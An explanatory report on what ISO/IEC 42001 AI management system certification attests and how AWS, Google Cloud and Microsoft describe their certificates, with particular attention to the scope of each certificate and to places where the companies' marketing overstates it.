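# How Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud cite ISO/IEC 42001 certification

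## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). Organisations of any size that provide or use AI products can adopt it voluntarily. An organisation that wants outside confirmation can hire a private auditing firm, called a certification body, to check its practice and issue a certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud announced such certificates in late 2024, and Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2025.

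An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews the organisation uses to govern its AI work. It does not cover an AI model or a product. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), states that the standard "does not certify products or services".

### How the standard works

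ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same template as ISO's other management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. They share clause numbers, titles and core definitions. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation works out its context and the scope of its system, and top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then plan for risks, run the processes, measure how well they work and correct what fails. Annex A lists reference controls, which are measures for limiting risks. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certification body Schellman, counts 38 of them under nine objectives in *ISO 42001*.

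Several controls cover impact assessment. The organisation must have a documented process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Control A.7.6, reproduced in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI data considerations and how ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 can help*, requires the organisation to define and document how it selects and carries out data preparation. Other controls cover supplier relations, including one on allocating responsibilities. NIST, the US standards agency, pairs that control in a comparison table with the part of its own AI risk framework on third parties.

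These controls require a procedure and a record of it, but they do not set how accurate or fair a system has to be. The control on testing likewise requires the organisation to document how it verifies and validates an AI system and to specify the criteria for using those checks. Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, quotes this control as an example of an unspecific one and finds many of the requirements too generic to implement directly. The consultancy promotes its own, more detailed guideline, but the quoted control supports its criticism. The requirements are generic because ISO wrote one text for every type of organisation, and a law firm that uses a chatbot and a company that trains models could hardly share a test threshold.

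The organisation also sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (clause 6.1.1), and its own management approves whatever risk remains after treatment (clause 6.1.3). Two firms running similar support chatbots can therefore both conform even if one tolerates twice as many wrong answers as the other, provided each set its limit through the required process and keeps to it. However, the risk assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the firm, and the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

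### From scope to certificate

The organisation prepares two documents before any audit. The first is the scope, which sets the boundary of the management system. The scope can be narrow, since a single department of a larger company can count as the "organisation", according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The second is the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation needs, with reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. The organisation may leave out an Annex A control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, and it may add controls of its own.

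The audit then follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for firms that certify management systems. The steps below come from *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), training slides by the International Accreditation Service (IAS).

In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation, check that the organisation understands the standard and has internal audits and management reviews under way, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. Sigman estimates that this takes one or two days. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, observe processes and review records to check whether the organisation does what its documentation describes. They examine only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer about this. They also assess whether the management system can keep the organisation within its legal obligations, but according to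 a note in the rulebook, this is "not a legal compliance audit". Sigman also warns that certification does not guarantee compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act.

It is less clear how much practice the auditors need to see. AIQI Consortium thinks a newly formed organisation could obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, as long as its procedures, policies and governance structures exist and it can produce evidence of them. This reading fits poorly with the purpose of stage 2, which is to evaluate implementation and effectiveness.

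When an organisation does not meet a requirement, the auditors record a non-conformity against the specific clause, with their evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a remedy, both of which the organisation must find itself. The certification body cannot grant a certificate until every major non-conformity is closed. For a minor one it needs only a plan for corrective action, so an organisation can hold a valid certificate with minor non-conformities still open. If the certification body cannot verify the fix for a major non-conformity within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The person who decides on certification must not have carried out the audit. Outsiders rarely learn what the auditors found, because under the confidentiality rules in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016) the certification body generally needs the client's written consent to disclose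 it.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system. The auditors review internal audits, earlier non-conformities, complaints, changes and how the organisation refers to its certification. According to Sigman, they check only a sample of the Annex A controls. A fuller recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires. Until then, the certification body can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

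### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but is not involved in certification and does not issue certificates, so no company can truthfully claim that ISO certified it. ISO also does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification.

Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and UKAS in Britain, assess the certification bodies that audit organisations. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* calls this arrangement a "chain of trust". According to Sigman, the accreditation body watches a certification body conduct an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its auditors every year. ANAB opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. On 24 September 2024, Schellman (2024) announced that it was the first certification body to gain ANAB's accreditation for the standard. By March 2026, BSI (2026) held accreditation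 from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA.

A firm can issue certificates without accreditation, and ISO cautions that lacking it does not necessarily make a firm disreputable. Johner Institute, however, considers unaccredited certificates to be of little value. Sigman, who works for an accredited firm, also advises choosing one, and points to an organisation that claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was officially out. At that time, ANAB had not yet opened its accreditation programme for the standard. Customers can check a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a global database of accredited certifications, or ask the certification body.

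### Two certificates, read closely

Certificates are short documents, and some companies post theirs online. The two below are examples from companies other than Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud. One belongs to Snowflake, a data-platform company audited by Schellman, a firm AWS also uses. The other belongs to Automation Anywhere, which sells automation software.

Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) confirms that Snowflake operates an AI management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Schellman limits the scope to the management system "supporting the Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services". The certificate names the services to identify which management system Schellman audited, and the conformity applies to that system, not to the services.

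The scope then lists Snowflake's roles as an AI producer (specifically, an AI developer) and an AI product and service provider. In ISO's vocabulary, producers include those who design, develop and test AI systems, and providers offer AI platforms, products or services. These roles help determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. Schellman lists no role for Snowflake as an AI customer or user, so readers can't judge from the certificate how Snowflake governs AI tools that its staff buy from others.

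The certificate then refers to the statement of applicability, version 2025.1, dated 29 January 2025. It does not include the statement's contents, so a reader cannot tell from the certificate which of the 38 controls Snowflake applies. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

The last audit day was 21 April 2025. Schellman made the certification decision and issued the certificate on 23 April. The certificate expires on 22 April 2028, with the first surveillance audit due by 23 April 2026. The second page lists one location, an office in Menlo Park, California, as the management system's main location. The text does not name an accreditation body, so a reader has to rely on any accreditation mark printed beside it or look up the certificate.

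Seven conditions appear at the foot of the page. Several are administrative. Snowflake must stay in compliance, the certificate depends on the yearly surveillance audits, and the document remains Schellman's property. Schellman also supplies the information "AS IS" and disclaims all warranties. Under the third condition, Schellman's auditors do not set out to detect or prevent criminal activity, and nobody should read the certificate as a guarantee that Snowflake is safe from breaches. This security disclaimer may be a carry-over from information-security certificates. None of the seven conditions mentions wrong, biased or harmful output from an AI system, the kind of failure a buyer of AI services might have in mind.

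The seventh condition is that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products or services". In July 2025, ISO made such a notice compulsory through ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, issued on 21 October 2025 and valid for three years, has a much more detailed scope. It covers all AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including its own models and third-party language models accessed through Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and AWS Bedrock. The company's roles are AI provider and AI user. A-LIGN certified the management system Automation Anywhere uses to handle the third-party models, not the models themselves.

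A-LIGN's wording also rules out that misreading more firmly than Schellman's. Schellman withholds permission to put a label on a product, while A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified, including products inside the scope. A-LIGN also bars the use of its mark, the accreditation mark and the certification number on products or with documents about them, and commits to act against misleading use.

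### The rule on claims

Both firms were applying clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs how certified organisations may refer to their certificates. Every certification body working under the standard must include this rule in a legally enforceable arrangement with its client, so the client is bound by contract, not by statute.

Under the clause, a client may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The text, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* (2024), allows "no ambiguity" about what has been certified and which certification body certified it. In *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, accepted that a company may still print on a bottle that it has a certified management system, so long as the statement refers "to the management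 system not to the product". Under clause 8.3.3, the statement must also identify the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body.

Cloud services have no packaging, so the important part for them is clause 8.3.4, which covers websites, brochures and advertising. As IAS words it, the client must not make or permit any misleading statement about its certification. It must not refer to the certificate in a way that implies "that the certification body certifies a product (including service) or process", or imply that the certification covers activities or sites outside the scope. If the certification body reduces the scope, the client must amend its advertising.

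Clause 8.3.5 requires the certification body to act on incorrect references to certification. It can request a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the offence and, if necessary, take legal action. The weakness is that the company making the claim pays the certification body that polices it. However, accreditation bodies oversee certification bodies, surveillance audits check how clients refer to their certificates, and outsiders can complain, though ISO directs them to the certification body first.

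A company follows the rule if its web page says "our AI management system, which covers service X, is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by firm Y". "Service X is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" presents the service itself as certified, which clause 8.3.4 forbids on a plain reading. The company can still name the service, since clause 8.2.2 requires the certification body to identify on the certificate the activities, products and services in scope. Some cases are less clear, such as a badge on a product page or a bare list of "certified" services. Their compliance depends on whether an ordinary reader would think the service itself had passed a test.

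## Which services and processes each company's certificate covers

AWS named four services when it announced its certificate. Microsoft began with two and had eight by May 2026, according to the trade press. Google names two whole product suites and one app, a broader but less precise description.

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 November 2024 | 6 December 2024 (Gemini app); 18 December 2024 (Google Cloud) | 25 March 2025 (365 Copilot); 17 July 2025 (Azure and Security Copilot) |
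| Services named | Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (workplace assistant), Textract (reading documents), Transcribe (speech to text) | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, Gemini app | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot; later additions |
| Certification body | Schellman | Not named on Google's compliance page | Mastermind |
| Accreditation body | ANAB | Not named on Google's compliance page | IAS |
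| Later audits | November 2025, no findings | None reported on Google's compliance page | March 2026, no non-conformities (365 Copilot) |
| Where to find the certificate | AWS Artifact, a customer portal | IAF CertSearch, a public register | Service Trust Portal, Microsoft's site for audit documents |

The certificates give the exact scope statements. The companies' web pages only paraphrase them, and in several places the paraphrases leave it unclear what is covered.

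### Amazon Web Services

Duffer announced the certificate for AWS and called the company the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AWS News Feed (2026), a digest of AWS posts, dates the announcement to 26 November 2024. Schellman, the certification body, had gained its accreditation from ANAB two months earlier.

Customers use Bedrock to build applications on models from several developers. Q Business uses a company's own documents to answer its employees' questions. Textract extracts text and data from scanned pages, and Transcribe turns recorded speech into text.

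On its ISO/IEC 42001 compliance page, AWS describes the certificate as covering "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services". This is accurate, since Schellman certified a process, not the services. AWS does not list the services on that page and refers readers to the certificate. It also does not describe the process there, so a reader learns little about how AWS assesses the risks of a service like Transcribe.

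AWS had its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Patil reports no findings from the audit in a February 2026 post, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. The timing fits the rule that the first surveillance audit must come within twelve months of the certification decision. If Schellman made that decision in November 2024, the certificate runs until November 2027. The absence of findings is some evidence that AWS maintained its management system after the initial audit, although surveillance auditors examine only part of a system.

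It is harder to tell whether AWS has added services since 2024. Patil names the same four services and mentions no additions, then links to a page for the "full list" of AWS services certified under ISO standards. That page, *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, which AWS updated on 25 February 2026, doesn't settle the question because its introduction names seven ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001.

The list includes the model-building and training service SageMaker AI, the image-analysis service Rekognition and the coding assistant Q Developer. AWS lists these three for other standards, but a customer who followed Patil's link could easily conclude that the AI certificate covers them. Many of the entries, such as the Route 53 domain-name service, are not AI services at all. The public evidence therefore supports coverage of only the four original services.

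AWS lists the services its certificate covers, but not individual models such as Amazon's own Nova. AWS offers Nova through Bedrock, so a management system that covers Bedrock should cover how AWS offers Nova to customers there. Whether it also covers how Amazon trains Nova depends on the roles and activities in the scope statement, which AWS does not reproduce on its compliance page.

### Google

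On 6 December 2024, Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) listed ISO/IEC 42001 among several new certifications for its Gemini chatbot on web and mobile. On 18 December, Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, announced an accredited certification for "our AI management system" in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Manfra correctly identified the management system as what was certified, but named neither the services in scope nor the certification body.

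Google states on its Google Cloud compliance page for ISO/IEC 42001 that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app are certified. It refers to a single certificate for all three and directs readers to the IAF CertSearch register. It doesn't name the certification body or report any surveillance audits, the first of which would have been due by late 2025. A current entry in the register would be reasonable evidence that the audits took place, because a certification body can suspend a certificate if the client doesn't allow them.

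"Google Cloud Platform" is a very broad scope, covering well over a hundred products, including plain storage and domain-name services. Workspace includes Gmail and Calendar. Google probably means that one management system governs the AI work across these suites. A buyer would still need to know which AI products are included, such as whether Google's tool for detecting money laundering is.

Google Cloud publishes a table showing which of its services are covered by three ISO security and privacy standards and several other kinds of audit. The table, last modified on 16 July 2026, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The clearest product-level statement is about Gemini for Google Cloud, a family of assistants for programmers, data analysts and cloud administrators, which Google Cloud marks as compliant with ISO/IEC 42001 in its product documentation.

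Google also publishes at least one of its other certificates in full. EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued it for Google's quality management system, which it has certified under ISO 9001 since June 2021. Companies can use different auditors for different standards, so EY CertifyPoint may not have audited Google's AI management system. EY CertifyPoint warns readers not to take the certificate as assurance of how well the certified organisation performs, a caution that applies to sample-based audits generally.

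#### The Coalfire assessment

Google's certification is easy to confuse with another outside review of its AI governance. In late 2023, Google worked with Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to assess Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes the part based on ISO/IEC 42001 as a readiness assessment, which imitates a certification audit. Coalfire's staff hold interviews about clauses 4 to 10 and the Annex A controls, and sort the gaps they find into major and minor non-conformities, which the client can fix before a real audit. Coalfire also assessed Google against 72 objectives drawn from NIST's AI risk framework.

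The assessment could not have led to an ANAB-accredited certificate then, because ANAB did not open its programme until January 2024. It also covered one platform, while Google's later certificate covers whole suites.

Pote and colleagues give more detail about Google's processes than Google's own certification pages do. Google added an analysis of harms from AI to its existing method for scoring security risks. It set objectives for AI governance through the same system of targets it used for information security. To catch inaccurate or unfair outputs, it combined automated tests, human evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Coalfire did not publish how many non-conformities it found, so outsiders cannot tell how close Vertex AI was to passing.

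In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey also call the work a "third-party AI readiness assessment". They quote a Coalfire assessor who praised Google's AI principles and said they dated back more than a decade. Google published those principles in 2018, about six years earlier, which is a reason to treat the praise with some care.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's first announcement was more specific than Google's. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, named Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat on 25 March 2025. The first is the assistant inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, and the second is its conversational interface. Bell also identified Mastermind as the certification body and IAS as the organisation that accredits it, and said that the certificate and audit report were on the Service Trust Portal. Access to the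 report helps customers, who could otherwise see only the outcome of the audit.

Microsoft (2025) announced a further certification on 17 July 2025, for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Foundry Models, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, is a catalogue of models that customers can build on, including OpenAI's. Security Copilot helps security staff investigate threats. Mastermind again did the audit. In the announcement, Microsoft wrongly calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited" but correctly names IAS as the accreditor in the same sentence.

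#### The processes behind Copilot

Microsoft publishes more than AWS or Google about the process its auditor examined. That process is based on the company's Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) describes the policy as covering six areas, including fairness, reliability and accountability. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also wrote a document explaining how its practices meet every Annex A control, though this is the company's own account and not the auditor's findings.

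In November 2025 Microsoft added STAR for AI Level 2, a certification from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance. It combines the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with two long questionnaires about AI and cloud controls. Microsoft supplied the answers, which people can read in a public registry without access to a customer portal. The association checks the answers for completeness, clarity and what it calls governance maturity.

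Microsoft changed several of these processes before the next audit, in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, it merged some steps in its reviews of new AI features, added a structured way to identify harms before release, and reserved senior oversight for systems with higher potential impact. It also began using AI agents in the reviews. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish trade article from May 2026, quotes Bell as saying the agents help draft the assessments and human experts check and approve them. An auditor would therefore want to see how often the experts change a draft, because approval could become a formality if they rarely do. Microsoft has not said whether Mastermind looked at this.

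#### Recertification or surveillance

The March 2026 audit produced no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft's *Recertified* announced the result as "recertification" for the second consecutive year.

No ISO rule requires a full recertification audit every year. On the usual three-year cycle, a certificate first issued in March 2025 would be due for surveillance by March 2026 and for recertification by March 2028. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*, a trade report on the announcement, refers to a "surveillance audit" that led to recertification. Bell's comment to Help Net Security also suggests that "recertification" here means the annual surveillance audit, since he called it "the annual proof point of continuous improvement".

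Mastermind most likely carried out a routine surveillance audit, and Microsoft used a grander word for it. The audit may have been somewhat larger than usual because Microsoft also added a service, and the rules allow a certification body to combine an extension of scope with a surveillance visit. Mastermind could also have done a full audit and started a new three-year cycle early. An expiry date of March 2028 on the current certificate would point to a surveillance audit, and March 2029 would point to a new cycle. A surveillance audit is smaller than a full audit, so a clean result from one deserves less weight.

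#### From two services to eight

Microsoft added Copilot Studio, a tool customers use to build their own AI agents, to its certification. Help Net Security reports that this brought the number of AI systems under "a single certified management system" from two to three. In April 2026, Microsoft's public *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* still listed only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

CentrumXP gives a longer list of certified products across the whole company:

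- Microsoft 365 Copilot
- GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant
- Microsoft Copilot Studio
- Microsoft Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians
- a version of Dragon Copilot for radiologists
- Microsoft Copilot Health
- Microsoft Foundry
- Security Copilot

Three of the eight besides Microsoft 365 Copilot have support from sources other than CentrumXP. Microsoft's July 2025 announcement covers Security Copilot, and Help Net Security confirms that Copilot Studio is covered. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lists ISO/IEC 42001 on its security and compliance page, the Copilot Trust Center, in a copy archived by ConductAtlas. The evidence for the two Dragon products and Copilot Health is weaker because it comes only from CentrumXP.

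The entry for Microsoft Foundry may be too broad. In July 2025 Mastermind certified the management system for Foundry *Models*, but Microsoft sells several other products under the Foundry name, including a service for running agents. Either the scope has grown since then or CentrumXP shortened the name.

The eight products may also fall under more than one certificate. Microsoft announced the Azure services separately from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Help Net Security describes a single management system that includes only three systems. A customer who uses GitHub Copilot should therefore check which certificate covers it, because the March 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot may not have covered it.

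### Services that run other companies' models

Bedrock, Foundry Models and Microsoft 365 Copilot run models that other companies trained. When such a service is in scope, the certificate covers how AWS or Microsoft manages the service, not how another company developed the model.

The provider of a service decides which models to offer, what checks they must pass first, who can use them, what filters apply to them, how staff monitor problems and when to withdraw a model. An auditor can examine these activities at AWS or Microsoft, but would have to visit the developer to examine how it chose the training data, trained the model and tested it before release. The standard's controls on suppliers link the provider to the developer, but the provider's certificate does not cover the developer.

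When Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified, it relied mainly on one family of OpenAI models, according to CentrumXP. By the March 2026 audit, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the default and customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models. Help Net Security reports that outside model providers go through security and privacy reviews before Microsoft integrates their models, and that business customers can switch those models off.

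Mastermind could check whether Microsoft had carried out its review of Anthropic and recorded the result, but it had no reason to inspect how Anthropic trained Claude. Security and privacy reviews also don't cover some things a customer may care about, such as whether a model gives biased answers. Microsoft's separate process for identifying harms may catch such problems, but it would test Microsoft's Copilot service as a whole, with Claude as one component.

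The arrangement lets Microsoft replace the models inside Copilot without starting certification again, as long as it follows its own process for changes. This is sensible, because a certificate lasts three years and models change much more often. However, a certificate from March 2025 therefore offers no direct evidence about a model that Microsoft added a year later.

The line is less clear when one company both trains the model and runs the service. Amazon developed Textract and Transcribe, so AWS has no outside supplier for them. Google DeepMind, a separate part of Google, develops the Gemini models that Google Cloud sells. A certificate for Google Cloud might cover that development, or Google DeepMind might be treated much like a supplier. The roles in the scope statement would help show which, because a certificate that lists Google Cloud as an AI producer covers more than one that lists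 it only as a provider.

A supplier's certificate also does not cover the companies that buy its services. Automation Anywhere, whose certificate covers products that use models through Azure, Google Vertex and Bedrock, needed its own audit even though all three suppliers had announced certificates. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", though its certificate may make their own certification easier. In May 2026 it released a guide, announced in *New compliance guide available*, that applies its "shared responsibility model" to ISO/IEC 42001. Under that model, AWS is responsible for the cloud services it runs, and customers are responsible for what they build and how they configure it. Microsoft lets customers use its certificate as evidence in their own assessments, but they must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and their Copilot setup.

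## How the companies present certification to customers and regulators

All three companies describe their certificates accurately in some places and overstate them in others, sometimes on the same page. One test is clause 8.3.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids a company to imply that the certification body certified a product or service.

### Claims about the management system

AWS has the most careful wording. It tells customers on its compliance page that an independent third party has validated that AWS "is taking proactive steps to ..." in its AI work. This describes what the company does, which is what Schellman audited, so it complies with the rule. It also guarantees little, because a company can take proactive steps and still sell a transcription service that makes many mistakes.

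Microsoft went slightly further in March 2025, when Bell wrote that a third party had validated its "application of the necessary framework and capabilities to effectively manage risks". This is still a claim about management, and auditors do evaluate effectiveness in stage 2, though only on a sample. Bell added that the validation "is intended to provide" customers with additional assurance. On its overview page, Microsoft writes that the validation "provides" this assurance.

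All three companies also say certification shows their "commitment" to responsible AI. The claim has some basis, because the standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. But the claim is very hard to disprove, so a buyer learns little from it.

### Claims about the product

Google made the boldest claim, writing in December 2024 that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Google's *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025) contains almost the same sentence about Gemini for Workspace, the assistant inside programs such as Gmail and Docs.

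On a plain reading, this breaks clause 8.3.4. Google mentions that the standard is for management systems but names Gemini as the thing certified. It also presents a finding about procedures as a judgment of how well Google did the work. An auditor can confirm that Google has a process for assessing harm and followed it in the cases sampled. But Google sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the auditor has no independent standard for applying the word "responsibly" to Gemini.

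Manfra similarly overstated what certification shows for Google Cloud, promising customers further assurance that its AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of quality or safety for a service to meet. Google nearly acknowledges this on its compliance page, noting that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", but it also calls its products "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant" there.

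In its July 2025 announcement for Azure, Microsoft said certification demonstrates that Foundry Models, "including Azure OpenAI models", and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party". Mastermind certified only the system Microsoft uses to manage its services, but a reader could easily conclude from this wording that Mastermind had tested OpenAI's models.

The phrase "certified AI services", which both Microsoft and Google use, is a milder case. It is defensible as shorthand for services within the scope of a certified management system, and a compliance specialist would probably read it that way. However, in the same list of benefits, Manfra also used the accurate version, "services supported by a certified AI management system", which is only five words longer.

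AWS is also unclear at times about what was certified. In the opening sentence of its announcement, Duffer refers to accredited certification "for the following AI services" and names Bedrock and the other three. This could mean either that the certificate covers how AWS manages those services or that the services themselves passed a test. A careful explanation comes three paragraphs later.

### Claims to be first

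AWS called itself the "first major cloud service provider to announce" an accredited certification, and the dates support this. Google announced its certificate for the Gemini app ten days later and its certificate for Google Cloud twelve days after that. But the AWS claim is only about announcements, and Google's two posts don't give the date of its certification decision. Patil repeated the claim in February 2026, when both competitors also had certificates.

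In December 2024, Google wrote that "no other generative AI offering for productivity and collaboration" had reached the same level of recognition. This may be true of the whole set of certifications Google was referring to, but it is doubtful for ISO/IEC 42001 alone, because AWS had already announced a certificate covering Q Business, an assistant for office workers. By April 2025, Google was making the narrower claim that it had the first certified assistant "for productivity and collaboration suites". This excludes Q Business, which is not part of an office suite like Workspace or Microsoft 365.

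Google also said that the certification showed Gemini to be the first in the industry "ready to support businesses and public sector organizations". This does not follow, because the auditors do not test whether a product is ready for use.

The April 2025 white paper contains a 14-row table that compares Gemini for Workspace and the Gemini app with Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. One row covers ISO 42001. According to the table's footnote, Google based the Copilot column on Microsoft's public compliance documentation as of 2 April 2025. Microsoft had announced Copilot's certificate eight days earlier, so the table should list Copilot as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An omission would be an error, even if it arose because Microsoft's documentation lagged behind its blog.

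The rows are also hard to compare because a tick means something different in each. GDPR and CCPA are privacy laws that companies must obey where they apply, FedRAMP High is a US government authorisation for cloud services, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary management standard.

Promevo, a reseller of Google's software, has used a nearly identical table dated 14 March 2025, eleven days before Microsoft's announcement. Its slides carry the slogan "Gemini is the first enterprise-ready, certified AI assistant", which presents the assistant itself as certified. Clause 8.3.4 applies to Google, not Promevo, but it forbids a certified company from making or permitting misleading statements. Google could therefore be responsible for the slogan if it supplied or approved it.

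Microsoft's claims of this kind are looser and harder to fault. It has called Copilot "one of the few AI solutions globally" with the certificate. Vaiti described Microsoft as "one of the first organizations" to gain the Cloud Security Alliance's additional certification, under a headline saying that Microsoft "leads the way".

### Endorsements by Snowflake and EY

AWS's announcement included an endorsement from Tim Tutt, a vice-president at Snowflake, which is an AWS customer. Tutt said that ISO 42001 certification means a company "has implemented a thoughtful AI management system", which is a fair description. He also said that AWS "has ISO 42001 certified services", and that knowing this gave Snowflake confidence in AWS's commitment to responsible development.

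Tutt did not report any test of Bedrock or the other services. Snowflake also had an interest in the standard's reputation. Five months later it obtained its own certificate, also from Schellman, and promoted it as a "prestigious international standard". The endorsement is still some evidence that large buyers value the certificate when they choose suppliers.

The consulting firm EY had a larger part in Microsoft's certification. EY's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* calls the firm "a long-time adviser and alliance partner" of Microsoft. Before certification, EY staff evaluated Copilot's features against the standard's requirements and worked with Microsoft to improve its practices. Mastermind then issued the certificate. Its auditors could not have advised Microsoft on improvements as EY did, because a certification body's auditors may not suggest remedies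 for the problems they find.

EY gives a more concrete picture of Copilot than the certification announcements do. It looked at:

- the impact assessments that product teams complete for AI features
- simulated tests for harms such as invented content, and for attempts to talk the model out of its rules
- safety systems, including filters that detect harmful prompts or answers and standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour
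- monitoring of the live product, with alerts to on-call engineers
- the staff in each product team who oversee AI risks

EY says it verified that Copilot's design "included layered safeguards", and it concludes that Microsoft's approach is "technically robust". It publishes no results from this work, such as how often the filters missed harmful content or how many simulated attacks succeeded, so readers can't judge from it how well the safeguards work.

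Microsoft's summary of EY's work is stronger than EY's own account. Bell (2025), in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, wrote that EY "validated the technical robustness of these layered safeguards". After describing EY's assessment, Bell introduced the certificate with the words "The result", without mentioning the certifier, Mastermind. A reader could mistake EY for the certifier, or count its evaluation as a second independent verdict. EY was a business partner helping Microsoft pass the audit, so its evaluation is better evidence of how Microsoft prepared than of how safe Copilot is.

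### Press reports of a "security audit"

Some news sites described Copilot's clean ISO/IEC 42001 audit of March 2026 as a security audit, although the standard covers AI management systems. Neowin's headline was *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*, and Windows Report's was *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. In Poland, CentrumXP called it a "key security audit".

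The articles are more accurate than their headlines. Windows Report explains that the standard "focuses on responsible AI management systems", and Neowin lists governance, transparency, human oversight and supplier management among the standard's subjects. In its short social-media announcement of 28 May 2026, which CentrumXP reproduces, Microsoft wrote only of "recertification independently validated for the second consecutive year" and did not use the word "security".

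Sellers often list ISO/IEC 42001 among security credentials, so it is understandable that people mistake it for one. Insight's *Gemini infosheet*, a leaflet on another reseller's website, places it among Gemini's "privacy and security certifications". Google's own white paper does much the same.

Prompt injection is a known threat to assistants like Copilot. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the assistant later reads. A security audit might include attempts at such an attack, whereas auditors of an AI management system check whether the company has a process for identifying and treating risks, which may include this one. "Zero issues" therefore meant that Mastermind found no breach of the standard's requirements in what it examined. A customer deciding how to protect its data could not conclude from this that Copilot had no security flaws.

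Among trade outlets, Help Net Security wrote that the certification "evaluates the AI management system", and Collab365 called it a governance audit.

### What customers can inherit

Microsoft tells Azure customers that they can speed up their own compliance by "inheriting governance controls aligned with emerging regulations". The idea of inheriting controls comes from cloud security. A company that rents servers doesn't run the data centre, so its auditor can accept the cloud provider's certificate as evidence about the data centre's physical security.

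Less of this carries over to AI management. A customer can rely on Microsoft's process for reviewing a model before adding it to Foundry, because only Microsoft can run that process. But most of the standard's requirements concern decisions that each organisation must make for itself: its AI policy, its limits for acceptable risk, and its assessment of how its own use of AI could affect people. A hospital using Microsoft's services, for example, must decide for itself how many errors are tolerable in a summary of a patient's record.

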